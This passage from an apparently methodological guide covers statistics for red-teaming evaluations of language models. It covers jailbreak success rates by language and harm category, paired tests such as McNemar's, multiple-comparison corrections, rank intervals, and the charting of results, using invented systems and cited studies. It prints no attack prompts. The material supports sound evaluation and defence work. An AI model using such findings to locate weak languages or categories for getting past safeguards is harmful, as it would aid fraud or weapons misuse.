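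Comparing averages over different sets of attacks can also mislead. Downey-Webb, Jogunola and Ajao (2025), in *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models*, tested four older models. In their main table, GPT-3.5 has the lowest average success rate, 1.25%, and Llama 2 averages 3.4%, but GPT-3.5's average covers two kinds of attack and Llama 2's covers four. On human-written attacks, the only kind with a result for every model in that table, Llama 2 had the lower rate (1.5% against 2.0%). The main table also lists a 0.5% success rate for the GCG attack on GPT-3.5, while a separate table of attacks transferred from Llama 2 lists 15.5%. Using the second figure would raise GPT-3.5's average to 8.75%.

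### Borrowing strength for small cells

System A complied with two of the five Swahili weapons requests. Reporting 40% relies entirely on those five results, while reporting the pooled 10% ignores them. *A Deep Learning Method for Comparing Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2023) calls these extremes no pooling and complete pooling. A *hierarchical model* uses *partial pooling*, which falls between them. It treats the true rates of the cells as draws from a common distribution and uses all the cells to estimate that distribution.

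In a simple version, the true rates follow a beta distribution with mean μ and strength *k*. The estimate for a cell with *s* successes in *n* requests is then

(*s* + *k*μ)/(*n* + *k*),

as if the tester had seen *k* additional requests with a success rate of μ. The cell's own data have a weight of *n*/(*n* + *k*), so large cells barely move and small ones move a lot.

The spread of the observed rates determines *k*. A's six cell rates have a mean of 20% and a variance of 0.0200. Chance variation within the cells accounts for about 0.0121 of that on average, which leaves about 0.0080 for real differences. A beta distribution has variance μ(1 − μ)/(*k* + 1), so *k* is about 19, rounded to 20 in the table.

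| Cell of system A | Observed | Weight of its own data | Partially pooled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| English fraud | 24/300 (8.0%) | 94% | 8.8% |
| English weapons | 4/100 (4.0%) | 83% | 6.7% |
| Hindi fraud | 12/60 (20.0%) | 75% | 20.0% |
| Hindi weapons | 3/20 (15.0%) | 50% | 17.5% |
| Swahili fraud | 5/15 (33.3%) | 43% | 25.7% |
| Swahili weapons | 2/5 (40.0%) | 20% | 24.0% |

The 95% Bayesian interval for Swahili weapons runs from 10% to 42%, about half as wide as the Wilson interval of 12% to 77%. It is still too narrow, because it treats μ and *k* as known when they are estimated from only six cells. A full hierarchical model includes the uncertainty in those estimates.

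Partial pooling makes estimates more precise overall but biases them for unusual cells. If A's true rate for Swahili weapons requests is 40%, the partially pooled estimate from five requests will average 24%. With 100 requests it would average 37%. *An Introduction to Inductive Statistical Inference* (2018) describes the general trade-off, in which the model fits each group's own data less well but predicts new data more reliably. That works well for a table of many cells, but a red team is often looking for the one cell where safeguards have failed.

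The result also depends on which cells the model treats as similar. The calculation above pulls Swahili weapons towards the average of all six cells. If the model pulled it towards A's overall Swahili rate of 35% instead, with the same *k*, the estimate would be 36%. A model with separate effects for language and category can use data from both the other Swahili cell and the other weapons cells. Testers should publish the raw counts next to the partially pooled rates and state what the model pools. They still have to choose the weights before combining the cells.

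Public institutes have begun to promote these models. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework and software from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. The framework is meant for evaluations where some groups have fewer than 20 results, whereas conventional tests need about 20 to 30 per group by the paper's rule of thumb. The tester has to specify the model, choose prior distributions and check that the computation has converged. NIST applied mixed models, a closely related method, to 22 language models and found that the method estimated performance more precisely than simple averages when its additional assumptions held.

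*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical models with three simpler methods. According to the paper, hierarchical models are still rarely used in AI evaluation. On a test of AI agents, the hierarchical model's estimate of how much reasoning helped was four times less sensitive to the amount of data than an estimate from resampling whole clusters. An independent replication would be useful because the comparison uses the HiBayES software and is meant to encourage its adoption.

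A tester can use cross-validation, which measures how well a model predicts results left out of the fit, to check whether partial pooling suits the data. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial with five laboratory tasks, fitted one set of models with separate effects for each task and another with partial pooling, then used cross-validation to choose a partially pooled model.

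Some mixed models do not pool the cells. Ford and colleagues' model shares information between requests and between raters, but it estimates language and harm category as ordinary fixed effects with only weak priors, so it does little to stabilise the rate of a small category.

### Separating weak safeguards from easy requests

No choice of weights makes a difference between two languages meaningful if the requests in one list are more effective than those in the other. Suppose a system complies with 5% of blunt requests and 30% of subtle ones in any language. If 80% of the English list is blunt but only 20% of the Swahili list is, the success rates are 10% in English and 25% in Swahili, even though the safeguards are equally strong in both languages.

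Testers can't reliably match difficulty by judgment alone. NIST estimated how hard the science questions in GPQA-Diamond were for 22 language models and found that chemistry questions were harder than physics and biology questions. The question writers' own difficulty labels were only weakly related to these estimates. These were knowledge questions, but there is little reason to expect people to be better at guessing which harmful requests a model will refuse.

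Translating one list of requests into every language controls for content, but the ranking of languages can still depend on the attack. Atil and colleagues ranked ten languages by safety across six models. English was the safest language for plain requests and the least safe under one of the two jailbreaks. Telugu was the third least safe for plain requests and the safest under both jailbreaks. They suggest that models understand the unusual wording of a jailbreak better in languages they know well. Anyone who reports that a system is weakest in Telugu therefore needs to name the attack.

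The most detailed attempt to separate these effects is the May 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, mentioned earlier for its treatment of missing responses. They sent 315 requests in ten languages, ten times each, to 61 model configurations. Their method, *item response theory*, comes from educational testing, where it separates the ability of students from the difficulty of questions. Here the models take the place of the students. The probability that configuration *j* responds safely to request *i* in language *L* is

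*f*( α_i × [ (θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL) ] ), with *f*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ_j | General safety of the configuration |
| δ_jL | How much safer or less safe it is in this language |
| β_i | Difficulty of the request in English, where "difficult" means hard to handle safely |
| γ_L | Additional difficulty of the language for all configurations |
| τ_iL | Additional difficulty of this request in this language |
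| α_i | How sharply the request separates safe from unsafe configurations |

The data alone can't determine all of these parameters, because raising γ_L by one and lowering every τ_iL in that language by one gives exactly the same predictions. So the researchers selected 40 *anchors*, requests that seemed to behave alike in every language, and held their τ close to zero. They measured the language effects against these anchors.

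In simulations where half of the requests changed difficulty in some languages, only 4% of the selected anchors were wrong when the shifts were split evenly between harder and easier. When all the shifts made requests harder, 60% were wrong, which is worse than picking anchors at random. If translation makes most requests on a list easier or harder to handle safely, this method may wrongly count that effect as a property of the language.

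In the study's best-known result, 22 of the 61 configurations were most vulnerable in English, contrary to the usual expectation. Finding this doesn't require the full statistical model. The 22 were all 16 Grok configurations, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. Many configurations share a language model, so they are not independent cases. When each language model is counted once, six of 16 were most vulnerable in English. Refitting the statistical model with each of the other nine languages as the reference kept the configuration count between 19 and 22.

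On the second dataset the count was again 22, but eight GPT configurations had replaced eight Grok configurations. The result is good evidence that English isn't always the safest language, but weaker evidence about which model families are affected. The researchers can't explain the result. The requests in the first dataset were written in English and may work better in English, though the researchers consider this unlikely because the pattern reappeared in a dataset built differently. Their main judge, GPT-5.2, also rated 45 of the 315 requests as harmless or mostly harmless.

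According to the estimates of τ, 44% of the non-anchor requests were harder to handle safely in Javanese than in English, after accounting for the general effect of the language. The share was 34% in Swahili and 17% to 27% in the other languages. The largest shifts were mostly in categories such as theft and weapons, so a list with many weapons requests could make a low-resource language look worse than a list about discrimination would. Testers who compare languages should use the same mix of categories in each, as the invented test does with three fraud requests for every weapons request.

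In the study, configurations that refused one kind of harm generally refused the others, which is some reassurance about combining categories. A single underlying factor was 7.4 times as strong as the next on the first dataset, but only 3.3 times as strong on the second, barely above the study's threshold of 3. Category weights may thus matter less than language weights for ranking systems, but a single safety score still leaves out real differences.

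### Dividing a fixed number of requests

The best way to divide a test between groups depends on which rate it is for. One common method is *proportional allocation*, which gives each group its share of the population:

*n*_g = *n* × *N*_g/*N*,

where *N*_g is the size of the group and *N* that of the population. Downey-Webb and colleagues used it to draw 200 prompts for each type of attack from a collection of 21,000 in six harm categories. The pooled rate then matches the population without further weighting, but small groups stay small. They report success rates for malicious use of 10.71% for one model and 21.42% for another, which match three and six successes in 28 prompts. If that was the denominator, the interval for the second rate runs from 10% to 40%.

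To make a weighted rate as precise as possible, the tester should choose group sizes that minimise the sum of *w*_g² *p*_g(1 − *p*_g)/*n*_g. The solution, known as *Neyman allocation*, is

*n*_g proportional to *w*_g √[ *p*_g(1 − *p*_g) ].

Groups get more requests if they have a larger weight or a success rate closer to 50%. If requests in some languages cost more, because native speakers have to write them and read the responses, the tester divides each language's share of the requests by the square root of its cost per request. A language that costs four times as much per request gets half as many requests as another language with the same weight and success rate.

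The table shows five ways to divide system A's 500 requests, with margins in percentage points calculated as if the system's true rates were the observed ones.

| English / Hindi / Swahili | Equal-weighted rate | 70/20/10-weighted rate | Swahili alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 400 / 80 / 20, the actual test | ±7.6 | ±3.2 | ±20.9 |
| 350 / 100 / 50, proportional to 70/20/10 | ±5.2 | ±2.8 | ±13.2 |
| 293 / 128 / 79, best for 70/20/10 | ±4.3 | ±2.7 | ±10.5 |
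| 167 / 167 / 166, equal sizes | ±3.4 | ±3.0 | ±7.3 |
| 114 / 174 / 212, best for equal weights | ±3.3 | ±3.5 | ±6.4 |

Equal sizes are a good default here. They give smaller margins than the actual test on all three measures, reducing the Swahili margin by almost two thirds, and they come within 0.4 points of the best possible margin for both weighted rates. The testers would have had to move more than half of the English requests to the other languages, and the only loss would have been in English precision, where the margin would have grown from ±2.5 to ±3.9 points.

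Neyman allocation requires a guess at each group's rate, usually from a pilot. A group without successes in the pilot has an estimated rate of zero, and the formula would give it no further requests. Adding one success and one failure to each group's pilot results prevents this. When testing several systems on the same requests, testers should average the group sizes the formula gives for each system and use the same allocation for all. They should also set a minimum number of requests for any cell whose rate they plan to publish.

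A tester can also decide during the test when to stop and where to send the next requests. The ordinary intervals in this section assume group sizes fixed in advance, so they may not have their stated coverage if the results determine when testing stops. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) develops Bayesian rules for how long to continue an evaluation. Adding requests wherever a system is failing raises its pooled rate, even though the system hasn't changed. If the testers of system A sent another 380 Swahili requests and the rate there stayed at 35%, the pooled rate would rise from 10.0% to 20.8%. The equal-weighted rate would stay at 20.3%, and its margin would shrink from ±7.6 points to ±3.4.

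## Comparing systems and ranking them

System A has the lower pooled rate (10.0% against 12.6%), while system B has the lower equal-weighted rate (14.0% against 20.3%). Before deciding which rate matters more, a buyer should use a confidence interval for each difference to check whether either gap is larger than chance alone could easily produce.

If the two rates come from separate samples, their variances add up:

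SE(difference) = √( SE_A² + SE_B² ).

The 95% interval is the difference ± 1.96 times its standard error. In English, the standard errors are 1.28 points for A and 1.62 for B, which combine to 2.07 for the difference.

| Comparison | Higher rate | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Pooled | B | 2.6 points | −1.3 to 6.5 |
| Equal-weighted | A | 6.3 points | −3.4 to 15.9 |
| English | B | 5.0 points | 1.0 to 9.0 |
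| Hindi | A | 3.8 points | −7.8 to 15.3 |
| Swahili | A | 20.0 points | −6.1 to 46.1 |

Only the English interval excludes zero. The test therefore shows that B fails more often than A on English requests of this kind, but not which system fails more often overall.

The formula has the weaknesses of the Wald interval, and Bowyer and colleagues found that its coverage falls far below 95% in small samples. They mention a better interval by Newcombe, which combines the Wilson limits of the two rates. Newcombe's interval for Swahili is −7.0 to 43.8. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian calculation, which also gives the probability that one system is worse than the other. With uniform priors, the probability that A's true Swahili rate is higher than B's is 92%. A company with customers in Kenya might reasonably act on that, but it would be weak support for a public claim.

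For rare harms, a ratio can be more informative than a difference. Rates of 0.1% and 0.2% differ by only 0.1 percentage points, but one system fails twice as often as the other. In English, B's rate is 1.7 times A's, with an interval of 1.1 to 2.7.

### Why overlapping intervals can mislead

The interval for the difference between two systems can exclude zero even when their separate intervals overlap, so checking for overlap, as readers often do, can miss a difference. This happens in English, where A's Wilson interval is 4.9% to 9.9% and B's is 9.2% to 15.6%.

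If the 95% confidence intervals for systems A and B don't overlap, their success rates differ significantly, but the rates can also differ significantly when the intervals overlap. For the true rates to be equal, A's observed rate would have to be too low and B's too high by enough to account for the gap, and both errors are unlikely to be large at once. With equal standard errors, the intervals stop overlapping when the observed rates are 3.92 standard errors apart, but a gap of 2.77 standard errors is already significant. When the intervals overlap, the reader therefore has to calculate a confidence interval for the difference.

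*A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), which tests the faithfulness of models' answers, reports that against one Llama model, the attacker Phi-3.5-mini succeeded 10.27% of the time (8.83% to 11.91%) and Phi-3.5-MoE 7.47% (6.24% to 8.91%). These intervals imply about 1,500 trials per attacker. They overlap slightly, but the difference is 2.8 points with an interval of 0.8 to 4.8, which excludes zero.

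One remedy is to draw shorter intervals. *League Tables and Their Limitations* (Goldstein and Spiegelhalter, 1996) did this in its charts comparing schools, using a method by Goldstein and Healy that sets the length so that two intervals fail to overlap only if the difference is significant. With equal standard errors, each interval extends 1.39 standard errors either way. This suits a reader who wants to compare two particular systems, but the intervals are too short to be 95% intervals for the individual rates.

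### Comparing the systems request by request

A and B received the same requests, and the calculation so far ignores this. The full English results are as follows.

| | B failed to refuse | B refused | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **A failed to refuse** | 20 | 8 | 28 |
| **A refused** | 28 | 344 | 372 |
| **Total** | 48 | 352 | 400 |

The 20 requests that succeeded on both systems and the 344 that failed on both contribute nothing to the difference. It comes entirely from the 8 that succeeded only on A and the 28 that succeeded only on B, so it is (28 − 8)/400, or 5.0 points as before. With *b* and *c* for these two counts, the paired standard error is

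√[ *b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n* ] / *n*.

The standard error here is √35/400, or 1.48 points, and the interval narrows from 1.0–9.0 points to 2.1–7.9. Getting the same precision from separate lists would take about 780 requests per system.

Pairing helps because some requests are hard for both systems to refuse, and this shared difficulty cancels out in the difference. The correlation between A's and B's English results is 0.50. Miller advises developers to publish this correlation, because a reader can then calculate the paired standard error from the two separate ones:

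√( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × correlation × SE_A × SE_B ).

If the correlation were 0.50 in every language, the pooled interval would be −0.2 to 5.4 and the equal-weighted interval would be −0.7 to 13.2. Both intervals include zero, so pairing would still not establish which system ranks higher on either overall measure.

*McNemar's test* uses the same counts. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, a request that succeeded on only one of them would be equally likely to have succeeded on A or B. The *p-value* is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. For a split of 28 to 8 among 36 such requests, the p-value is 0.0012. An unpaired test gives about 0.016. By convention, a result is significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

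The test also shows when a sample is too small. Five disagreements that all go the same way have a p-value of 0.0625, so at least six are needed for significance. In Swahili, A complied with seven requests and B with three. The lowest p-value possible with these totals is 0.125, which would occur if B's three were all among A's seven, leaving four disagreements, so the difference could not have been significant.

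Testers can plan for this. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *d*, they need about

*n* = 7.85 × *v*/*d*²

requests, where *v* is the variance of the difference on one request. For the English results *v* is 0.0875, so detecting five points takes 275 paired requests. With separate lists it would take 536 per system. Detecting two points takes about 1,720 even with pairing.

Repeated attempts help more in a paired comparison than in estimating a single rate, because pairing cancels out the shared difficulty and random variation between attempts then makes up more of the remaining uncertainty. In Miller's example with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

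Related requests still need clustering, which testers can apply to the differences between systems just as they would to the scores. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) compared two designs for a healthcare agent by replaying the same 20 attack scenarios on five models. McNemar's test treats the resulting 100 pairs as independent, even though each scenario appears in five of them. As a check, the researchers counted how many of the five models each scenario succeeded on and compared those counts between the designs, which correctly makes the scenario the unit of analysis.

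Using identical attacks doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, analysed a red-teaming competition and found that attacks developed against robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way around. If testers develop attacks on a weak system and then try them on a strong one, the strong one may look safer than it would against attacks made for it.

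### When there are many comparisons

If two systems are equally safe everywhere, a test with a 5% error rate finds a false difference in one of 20 comparisons on average. Comparing them in 12 categories produces an average of 0.6 false differences, with a 46% chance of at least one if the tests are independent. Comparing them in ten languages adds another 0.5. Comparing them in all 120 category-language cells produces about six, or somewhat fewer if the cells are very small. Within one system, 12 categories form 66 pairs and ten languages form 45, so a tester who compares every pair should expect about three false differences among the categories and two among the languages.

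The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false difference at 5% or less. *Holm's method* gives the same guarantee but misses fewer real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one less than that number, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

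The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the *false-discovery rate*, the average share of false differences among those the tester reports. With *m* tests, the tester finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th smallest p-value is at most 0.05*k*/*m*, then reports the differences with the *k* smallest p-values. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways.

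The table applies all three to an invented comparison of systems E and F in six categories, using McNemar's test.

| Category | Only on E | Only on F | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fraud | 3 | 18 | 0.0015 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| Cybercrime | 6 | 20 | 0.0094 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| Hate speech | 12 | 2 | 0.0129 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
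| Weapons | 4 | 14 | 0.0309 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| Privacy | 4 | 13 | 0.0490 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| Self-harm | 7 | 4 | 0.5488 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Five categories show a difference without a correction, one with Bonferroni, two with Holm and four with Benjamini-Hochberg. A developer who publicly claims that a competitor is weaker in a category should use Holm. A red team choosing categories for further testing can use Benjamini-Hochberg, since a false positive only leads to some extra requests.

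The number of tests must include every comparison the testers looked at, reported or not. With 120 cells, the Bonferroni limit is 0.0004, and a cell needs at least 13 disagreements, all in the same direction, for its p-value to fall below that limit. Few cells have that many, so testers should choose a handful of main comparisons in advance and treat the rest as exploratory.

The Bonferroni correction also applies to intervals. For three languages, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.39, which widens the paired English interval to 1.5–8.5. The interval still excludes zero, so B's higher English rate remains statistically significant.

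### How certain a ranking is

Leaderboards compare every system with every other one, but an overall test such as Cochran's Q, which extends McNemar's test to more than two systems, can show only that the systems aren't all equal. *A Red Teaming Framework* reports a p-value below 10⁻⁶⁴ for its eight attackers, but Phi-3.5-MoE ranked above Qwen2-72B against the smaller of two Llama models and below it against the larger one.

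A tester can report the uncertainty of a ranking as an interval. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter recommend simulating many plausible sets of results, ranking the institutions in each, and reporting the range that contains 95% of an institution's ranks. For AI systems, a tester can use the bootstrap described earlier, as long as each round includes every system's result on each request or cluster drawn. The tester then ranks the systems in every round.

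This bootstrap overstates the certainty of the ranking when systems are nearly tied. The resampled rates centre on the observed ones, so a system that came first by luck also comes first in too many of the resamples. The bootstrap also accounts only for chance, not for how the rate is calculated. Resampling A and B separately would put A first in about 90% of draws by the pooled rate, but B first in about 90% by the equal-weighted rate.

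Mogstad, Romano, Shaikh and Wilhelm developed a method with firmer guarantees, summarised in *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (Bazylik, Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2024). It starts with simultaneous confidence intervals for the differences between all pairs of systems. A system's best possible rank is then one more than the number of systems that are clearly better, and its worst is the total number of systems minus the number that are clearly worse.

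Suppose three more systems, G, H and J, each receive 400 English requests. The five systems form ten pairs, so a simple Bonferroni correction multiplies the standard error of each difference by 2.81. The calculations in the table don't account for any matching of results by request.

| System | Rate | Place | Clearly better systems | Clearly worse systems | Possible places |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|---:|
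| G | 4.0% | 1 | None | B, J | 1 to 3 |
| A | 7.0% | 2 | None | J | 1 to 4 |
| H | 8.0% | 3 | None | J | 1 to 4 |
| B | 12.0% | 4 | G | J | 2 to 4 |
| J | 20.0% | 5 | G, A, H, B | None | 5 |

A's lead over B is no longer established, because each of ten comparisons needs stronger evidence than a single comparison would. Pairing establishes the lead again and narrows the rank ranges to 1 to 3 for A and 3 to 4 for B. A buyer who had decided beforehand to compare only A and B wouldn't need the correction.

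Only J has a definite rank. For the others, the testers should report two groups of systems that the data can't separate: G, A and H, then A, H and B. The groups overlap because G is clearly better than B, but neither can be distinguished from A or H. Putting each system in only one tier would create a boundary that the data don't support.

Large rankings are often fairly certain at the ends and uncertain in the middle. *csranks* (2024), a software package that computes confidence intervals for ranks, includes an example from the PISA school tests in mathematics. The interval for the United Kingdom's rank runs from 7 to 23, while Colombia's contains only 37. In a sample of 75 English schools and colleges, Goldstein and Spiegelhalter estimated that about two thirds of all pairs could not be statistically distinguished. They concluded that such rankings can be used to identify schools for closer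 study but not to judge an individual school.

Rankings from small samples are also unstable over time. *Annual league tables of mortality in neonatal intensive care units* followed nine hospital units for six years and found that their ranks fluctuated substantially. Marshall and Spiegelhalter, in *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics*, warn that small institutions may receive undeserved blame or credit. Likewise, when languages are ranked by jailbreak success rate, those with the fewest requests tend to land at the top or bottom by chance.

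Partial pooling reduces these extremes but doesn't make the ranking more certain. When Goldstein and Spiegelhalter applied it to Scottish health boards, the estimated rates became more accurate, but they also moved closer together, which made the ranks more uncertain.

### Testing a safeguard before and after

A developer who adds a safeguard can get paired results by sending the same requests to the system with and without it. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) tested a method for building protective software around AI agents, using 15 cells of 70 attack tasks each. The reduction was significant in 13 cells under McNemar's test, and the paper reports non-overlapping separate intervals for 11.

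Across all 1,050 pairs, the safeguard blocked 385 attacks that had succeeded without it, and 11 attacks succeeded only with it. The paper gives a p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁷⁸, which is a very poor guide to the size of the effect. The counts imply a drop of 35.6 percentage points in the attack success rate, with an interval of 32.6 to 38.6 if the pairs are independent. If the same tasks were reused across models, the interval should be wider.

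The two cells without a significant drop are not evidence that the safeguard works less well there. Suppose a safeguard lowers one system's rate from 12% to 7% and another's from 7% to 4.5%, with each rate measured on 400 separate requests. Only the first drop is significant, but it is just 2.5 points larger than the second, and the interval for that difference runs from −2.7 to 7.7 points, so the safeguard may work equally well on both systems. The benchmarking consortium MLCommons publishes a Resilience Gap, which is the fall in a system's rate of acceptable responses when it comes under attack. To claim that one system has a smaller gap than another, a tester needs the same kind of interval for the difference between the gaps.

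Retesting only the requests that succeeded before exaggerates the improvement, because some of them would fail on a second try even without a new safeguard. Developers should retest the whole list, or run the old version again alongside the new one.

### Intervals on differences in published tests

Public comparisons rarely include intervals for differences. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares a Chinese model with several others and gives error bars for each model, but not for the differences between them. Some bars show one standard error and others a 95% interval. Readers may wrongly dismiss a difference because two 95% intervals overlap, but with standard-error bars they may wrongly accept one because the bars don't overlap. Two standard-error bars of equal length that barely miss each other are only two standard errors apart, short of the 2.77 needed for significance.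 CAISI does hedge its conclusions, for example calling GLM-5.2 "probably more robust" against agent hijacking than other open-weight models. CAISI's test of malicious cyber requests has only 30 items. If results on such a test were not paired by item, the difference between rates of 20% and 40% would be 20 points, with a 95% interval of ±23 points.

*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026), a study from ETH Zurich, reports intervals on differences between versions of prompts rather than between systems. It compared translated harmful prompts with versions that also substituted local people, groups or events. For Apertus-8B, the attack success rate was 10.1% (8.4% to 11.9%) for translated prompts and 12.2% (8.4% to 16.5%) for localised ones. The first interval lies almost entirely within the second, but the paired difference over 58 languages was 2.25 percentage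 points, with an interval of 1.28 to 3.24. The study also applied Holm's correction across models.

Pairing explains only part of this narrowing. The separate intervals come from resampling the 200 original requests. The interval for the difference comes from resampling languages while keeping the requests fixed, so it describes how the result would vary with other languages, not with other requests. On a second list of requests, the difference for the same model was −1.86 points (−2.59 to −1.03). That interval is entirely below zero, whereas the one from the first list was entirely above it. A later run on the first list gave a difference of 0.96 points (−0.28 to 2.13).

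The study's finding that the effect depends on the model holds up, but its intervals don't support a general claim that localised prompts work better against Apertus-8B. That claim would require intervals computed by resampling the requests as well as the languages.

### Showing that two systems are equally safe

A non-significant difference may mean that the systems are equally safe or that the test was too small to tell. Neuwinger and colleagues report examples of both. Localising the prompts changed the success rate for one Olmo model by 0.13 points (interval −0.58 to 0.87), and adding jailbreak wrappers changed it for a smaller Olmo model by −2.6 points (interval −7.1 to 2.0). Neither change is significant, but the first interval rules out any effect larger than one point, at least for those requests, while the second allows a drop of seven points.

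To show *equivalence*, testers choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant, and check whether the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within it. The usual procedure is two one-sided tests at the 5% level, which gives the same result as checking whether the 90% interval lies within the margin. For the pooled rates of A and B, that interval is −0.7 to 5.9 points, so the systems count as equivalent only if the margin is about six points or more.

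Often a developer only needs to show that a new version is not much worse than the old one, which statisticians call *non-inferiority*. A's pooled rate is lower than B's, though not significantly, and one end of the interval shows that A is at most 0.7 points worse with 95% confidence. A buyer who prefers A for its price and accepts a margin of one point can choose it on that evidence if the pooled mix of languages matches the buyer's own.

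The margin should depend on the harm and on the rates themselves. Two percentage points may be acceptable when both systems fail on 20% of fraud requests, but for weapons requests that succeed 1% of the time, a two-point margin would allow the rate to triple. Smaller margins require more requests. If two systems both have a true rate of 7% and their results have a correlation of 0.5, an evaluation needs about 1,400 paired requests for an 80% chance of showing that they are within two points of each other, and about 5,600 for the same chance of showing that they are within one point.

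## Presenting the results in tables and charts

System A's six cells give three different answers to the question of where it is most vulnerable.

| Cell of system A | Successes | Requests | Rate | Lower limit (Wilson) | Upper limit (Wilson) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| English fraud | **24** | 300 | 8.0% | 5.4% | 11.6% |
| English weapons | 4 | 100 | 4.0% | 1.6% | 9.8% |
| Hindi fraud | 12 | 60 | 20.0% | 11.8% | 31.8% |
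| Hindi weapons | 3 | 20 | 15.0% | 5.2% | 36.0% |
| Swahili fraud | 5 | 15 | 33.3% | **15.2%** | 58.3% |
| Swahili weapons | 2 | 5 | **40.0%** | 11.8% | **76.9%** |

English fraud has the most successes, but only because the testers made 300 of their 500 requests in that category. Counts give a fair ranking only when the denominators are equal. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness* leaderboard, which the company retired in January 2025, could rank models by their number of violations because every model answered the same 1,000 prompts.

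Swahili weapons has the highest rate, but that rate comes from only five requests. Swahili fraud has the highest lower limit, so it has the strongest evidence of a high rate. Sorting by the lower limit is therefore a good way to decide what the developer should fix first. It also moves small cells down the list, so a serious weakness that the testers barely probed can end up near the bottom. Sorting by the upper limit brings such cells to the top and shows where more requests would be most useful.

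### Why small cells end up at both ends of a list

Suppose a system's true success rate is 10% in all 40 cells, of which 20 have 100 requests each and 20 have five. Most of the large cells will have observed rates between 5% and 16%. A cell with five requests can't have a rate in that range, because its only possible rates are 0%, 20%, 40% and so on. On average, 12 of the small cells will have no successes and eight will have at least one. A list sorted from highest to lowest rate will therefore usually start with about eight small cells, continue with the 20 large ones and end with the other 12 small ones, although all 40 are equally vulnerable.

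A *funnel plot* makes this pattern visible. It shows each cell as a dot, with the number of requests on the horizontal axis and the success rate on the vertical one. A horizontal line marks the overall rate. Two curves enclose the range in which about 95% of cells would fall if they all had that rate. The curves are far apart on the left, where cells are small, and close together on the right. The usual formula for them is

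*p̄* ± 1.96 √[ *p̄*(1 − *p̄*)/*n* ],

where *p̄* is the overall rate and *n* the number of requests in the cell. For five requests and an overall rate of 10%, this puts the upper curve at 36%, so A's Swahili weapons cell would lie outside. But two or more successes in five requests have an 8% chance at a true rate of 10%, which is not especially rare. Small cells need limits from the binomial distribution itself, as in this table.

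| Cell of system A | Requests | Limits if the true rate is 10% | Observed rate | Position |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Swahili weapons | 5 | 0% to 40% | 40% | Inside |
| Swahili fraud | 15 | 0% to 27% | 33% | Above |
| Hindi weapons | 20 | 0% to 25% | 15% | Inside |
| Hindi fraud | 60 | 3% to 18% | 20% | Above |
| English weapons | 100 | 5% to 16% | 4% | Below |
| English fraud | 300 | 7% to 14% | 8% | Inside |

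The cell with the highest rate is inside the funnel, while three others are outside. Chance alone would put at most 0.3 of the six cells outside on average, so A's vulnerability very probably varies between cells. System B has an overall rate of 12.6%, and all six of its cells are inside. B's results therefore give no good reason to think that any cell differs from the rest, even though sorting them by rate would place Swahili weapons (1/5) as the weakest cell and English weapons (9/100) as the strongest.

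### Percentages, colours and bars

A percentage without its denominator can make an improvement look like a deterioration. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) tests a filter against jailbreaks in several languages. On one set of Chinese prompts to the model Qwen3-4B, the filter cut the number of successful attacks from 106 to four, but the success rate in the paper's table rose from 21.2% to 66.7%. These figures imply a denominator of 500 without the filter and six with it, presumably because the second rate covers only the prompts that got past the filter. Over all 500 prompts, the rate fell to 0.8%. In a bar chart of the two printed rates, the filter would appear to have more than tripled the success rate. Readers can work out the denominators only because the table also gives the number of successes.

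When every rate has the same denominator, the caption can state it once. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* states that each combination of attack and model has 50 requests, and warns next to the table that the attacks had different budgets, so the table doesn't compare them under equal conditions. It also gives the unchanged requests a separate row. The attack ICA's 44% success rate on Vicuna under the rubric-based judge is less impressive with this baseline, because the same requests have a 24% success rate without any attack.

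Heat maps are popular for large grids, and *Minionese* uses them to show success rates by language and type of attack. The colour of a cell usually depends only on the rate. In a heat map of system A, the darkest cell would be Swahili weapons, and its two successes in five would have the same shade as 200 in 500. The tester can print the counts in the cells if there is room, or hatch every cell with fewer than a stated number of requests. A cutoff of 30 would mark three of A's six cells, but it is only a rough warning, since a cell with six successes in 30 would go unmarked and still have an interval of 9.5% to 37.3%.

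Much plotting software stretches a heat map's colour scale to fit the data, so B's rates of 9% to 20% would span the same range of shades as A's rates of 4% to 40%. Heat maps that readers will compare need the same fixed scale, starting at zero.

Bars without intervals have the same problem as colours, and a shortened axis also exaggerates differences. The pooled rates of A and B are 10.0% and 12.6%. If the axis starts at 9%, B's bar is 3.6 times as tall as A's, although its rate is only 1.26 times as high. Bars should therefore start at zero. A shortened axis is less misleading with dots because readers judge them by position, not length.

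### Decimals, maxima and ratios

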